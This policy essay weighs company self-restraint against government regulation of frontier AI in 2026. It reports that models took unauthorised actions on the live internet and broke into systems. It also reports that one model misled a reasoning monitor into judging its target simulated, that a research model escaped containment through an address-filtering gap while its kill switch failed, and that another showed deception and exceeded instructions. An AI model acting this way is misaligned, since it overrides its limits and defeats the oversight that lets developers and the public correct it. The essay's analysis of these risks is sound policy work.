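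Anthropic was slow to understand what had happened. Its first search missed a January break-in, which staff found only in August. In July, the company had described the other three break-ins as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and that they had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this serious. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated.

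This is evidence against the claim that companies know enough to manage the risk alone, but it gives little reason to think a government would have known more. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, published its mistakes and agreed to give METR, a non-profit evaluator, wide access to its records and staff. An outside inspector would have struggled to do that search without the company's help. A government might help by legally requiring other companies to search as thoroughly.

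Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one further case, found by the UK AI Security Institute, a government agency. During a test by the institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute reported the incident, which shows that a government can have staff capable of testing these models. But it had deliberately given the model internet access, so its testing also exposed outsiders to some risk.

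OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence in favour of firms. After one of its models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, the company halted part of its research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring of models, which uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

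OpenAI spent money and lost time on these measures, although no law required it to stop. A theory in which companies care only about the next quarter's results would not have predicted this. However, the pause was short and followed an incident that had already harmed another company. A developer with a three-month lead over its rivals can lose two weeks and stay ahead, so the pause does not show that OpenAI would wait for two years.

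A second pause showed that a firm can want to contain a model and still fail. In September an internal research model escaped its restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the kill switch failed. OpenAI had already been strengthening its containment for weeks. It now had the motive that economists usually assume a regulator has, but it still could not enforce its decisions on its own model.

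KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI also said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. OpenAI itself decided when it was confident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause ended on 1 October and describes a system that can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a real improvement, though outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's account of it.

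In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond instructions without checking back. Shelving the model was costly, but ordinary market incentives can partly explain the decision. Much of the harm would have fallen on paying customers, who don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

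Political pressure may also have contributed. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the company gave up weeks of sales but kept its place in the market. The episode fits sincere caution, concern for customers and fear of regulators about equally well.

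Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally is more damaging to the case for relying on companies. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) describes an open letter that cites the decision as a reason not to trust the company. The charge of bad faith may be unfair, since a lone pause could have handed the lead to a less careful rival. But whether or not Anthropic acted in bad faith, it dropped the promise under competitive pressure. A voluntary promise to stop is least reliable when keeping it would be expensive, which is when the public would need it most.

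### Why companies ask for limits

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on ways to slow automated AI development. Executives made similar calls in September. In an interview that month, Altman told Oreskovic (2026) that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

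Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief lobbyist, made a more detailed request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules that depend on what a model can do and apply only to the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems. He also announced support for four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to endorse.

These calls are consistent with a coordination failure, because a company that slows down alone can lose customers to its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the company's 30 November post, attributes this argument to OpenAI, which also described its pause as a competitive disadvantage.

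These calls for a slowdown are also consistent with a bid for protection, since a shared slowdown could save all the leading companies money. Lehane's exemption for start-ups is evidence against the suspicion that large companies want costly rules that small ones can't afford, but the large companies may still want relief from competing with each other. The employees' letter is slightly better evidence of sincerity, because researchers who call for a slowdown risk annoying their employers, though many of them probably own shares and so could gain from a slowdown too.

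The companies' motive for asking for regulation matters less than it seems for choosing between companies and governments, because neither sincerity nor self-interest is a reason to leave them alone. If they are sincere, they are admitting that competition stops them from being as careful as they think they should be. If they are seeking protection, the public should not rely on their goodwill to manage the risk.

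The proposed limit is more informative, because some limits are easier to get around than others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits that use perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed threshold.

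Outsiders could check a perplexity score more easily than a claim to have taken "adequate precautions", provided everyone used the same test text and the developer had not trained on it. But perplexity measures general ability, not danger. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how likely they are to break into computers, particularly after further training. OpenAI would also use other tests. It has left the exact threshold open, and whoever sets it will decide which companies have to stop first.

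Companies might not need a government to start setting safety standards. *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* (李), a Chinese news report, describes talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about a joint standards body. Altman wanted to proceed even without legislation, but said that global coordination would need governments. A private body could agree on tests quickly because its members understand the technology, but it could not force the fifth company in the earlier example, which accounted for most of the risk, to join.

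### What governments did in 2026

Governments also discussed the risk more than they acted on it. A speech, a legal power and the use of that power are very different kinds of evidence. The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Government | Talk | Legal power | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Support for common safety standards | Can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers | Questions to companies; formal investigations reportedly planned |
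| United States | Accord with companies; talks with China | General consumer protection law; no federal law specific to frontier AI | Subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| China | Warnings about loss of control; plans for more AI law | Rules for chatbots and other AI services | No known action over loss of control of a frontier model |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). A developer with yearly turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. A fine of that size is enough to make it answer questions and keep records, but the cap does not rise with the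 size of a catastrophe.

By October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption protects the companies, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest during testing, before a model is sold, which is when the break-ins happened.

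The EU also postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay is some evidence that governments retreat under pressure. It is little evidence of how the EU treats catastrophic risk, because the postponed duties mainly concern uses such as recruitment and education, and the EU let its powers over the most capable general models begin on time.

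The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena compels an answer, and so addresses the government's main weakness, its lack of information.

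The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which Congress did not design for this purpose. That power clearly covers a company that misleads customers about its safeguards, but it is less clear how well it covers one that openly takes a small chance of harming everyone. The investigation is good evidence that a government can start asking questions without a new law, but weak evidence that it could stop a dangerous training run.

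The White House has also acted informally. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the administration approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Officials noticed a security risk before the model's full release, which supports the case for regulation. But officials who choose customers one at a time, without published rules, have many favours to give, as public-choice economists can point out. The same administration was trying to block state AI laws.

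The talks between the United States and China matter because no national law binds a developer in another country. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

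An incident channel could be useful because it would let one government warn the other that an attack had come from an escaped model and not from its army. Neither side would have to give up any capability, so rivals would want a channel whether they intended to keep racing or to slow down. A limit on training that each could verify in the other's data centres would be much stronger evidence of restraint, but they have announced nothing of that kind.

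Chinese officials have become more willing to discuss loss of control over AI. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that runaway AI development could threaten human survival. That month China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life. Until those standards exist, this shows what officials are prepared to consider but not what they will enforce.

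### Was Tabarrok right about misalignment?

In April 2024, Tabarrok wrote that regulation of misalignment was "not in the Overton window for any government", meaning that politicians would not seriously consider it. There were already exceptions. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act a month earlier, and its preamble mentions "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The US government had also just recruited Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, for a senior post at its new AI Safety Institute.

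By 2026 the claim was false. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, both of which address loss of control. The original FRONTIER Act would let a federal official suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Regulators on two continents were questioning companies about models that had exceeded their instructions.

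Tabarrok's reasons for the claim have held up better than the claim. He expected governments to neglect harm that is distant, global and invisible to voters. Much of the change followed recent, easily understood incidents with identifiable victims, which is when he would expect politicians to start caring. The EU and the FTC were investigating break-ins that had already happened. Congress had still not passed a law to address catastrophic AI risk, and the US and Chinese governments had not accepted any verifiable limit on their own AI.

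His expectation that governments would press ahead with AI for military reasons also remains plausible, but it does not justify leaving companies unregulated. Rules that slow commercial research might even slow military projects that depend on it.

Companies did more than governments to restrain AI development in 2026. OpenAI paused its own training twice, while the strongest government actions were requests for information and one request to delay a release. This supports Tabarrok's view that companies have some reason to protect their future. It is weaker evidence that they would restrain themselves in the hardest case, because they chose pauses they could withstand and decided themselves when to end them. Only governments can issue an order that binds every developer, and by early December none had tried to.
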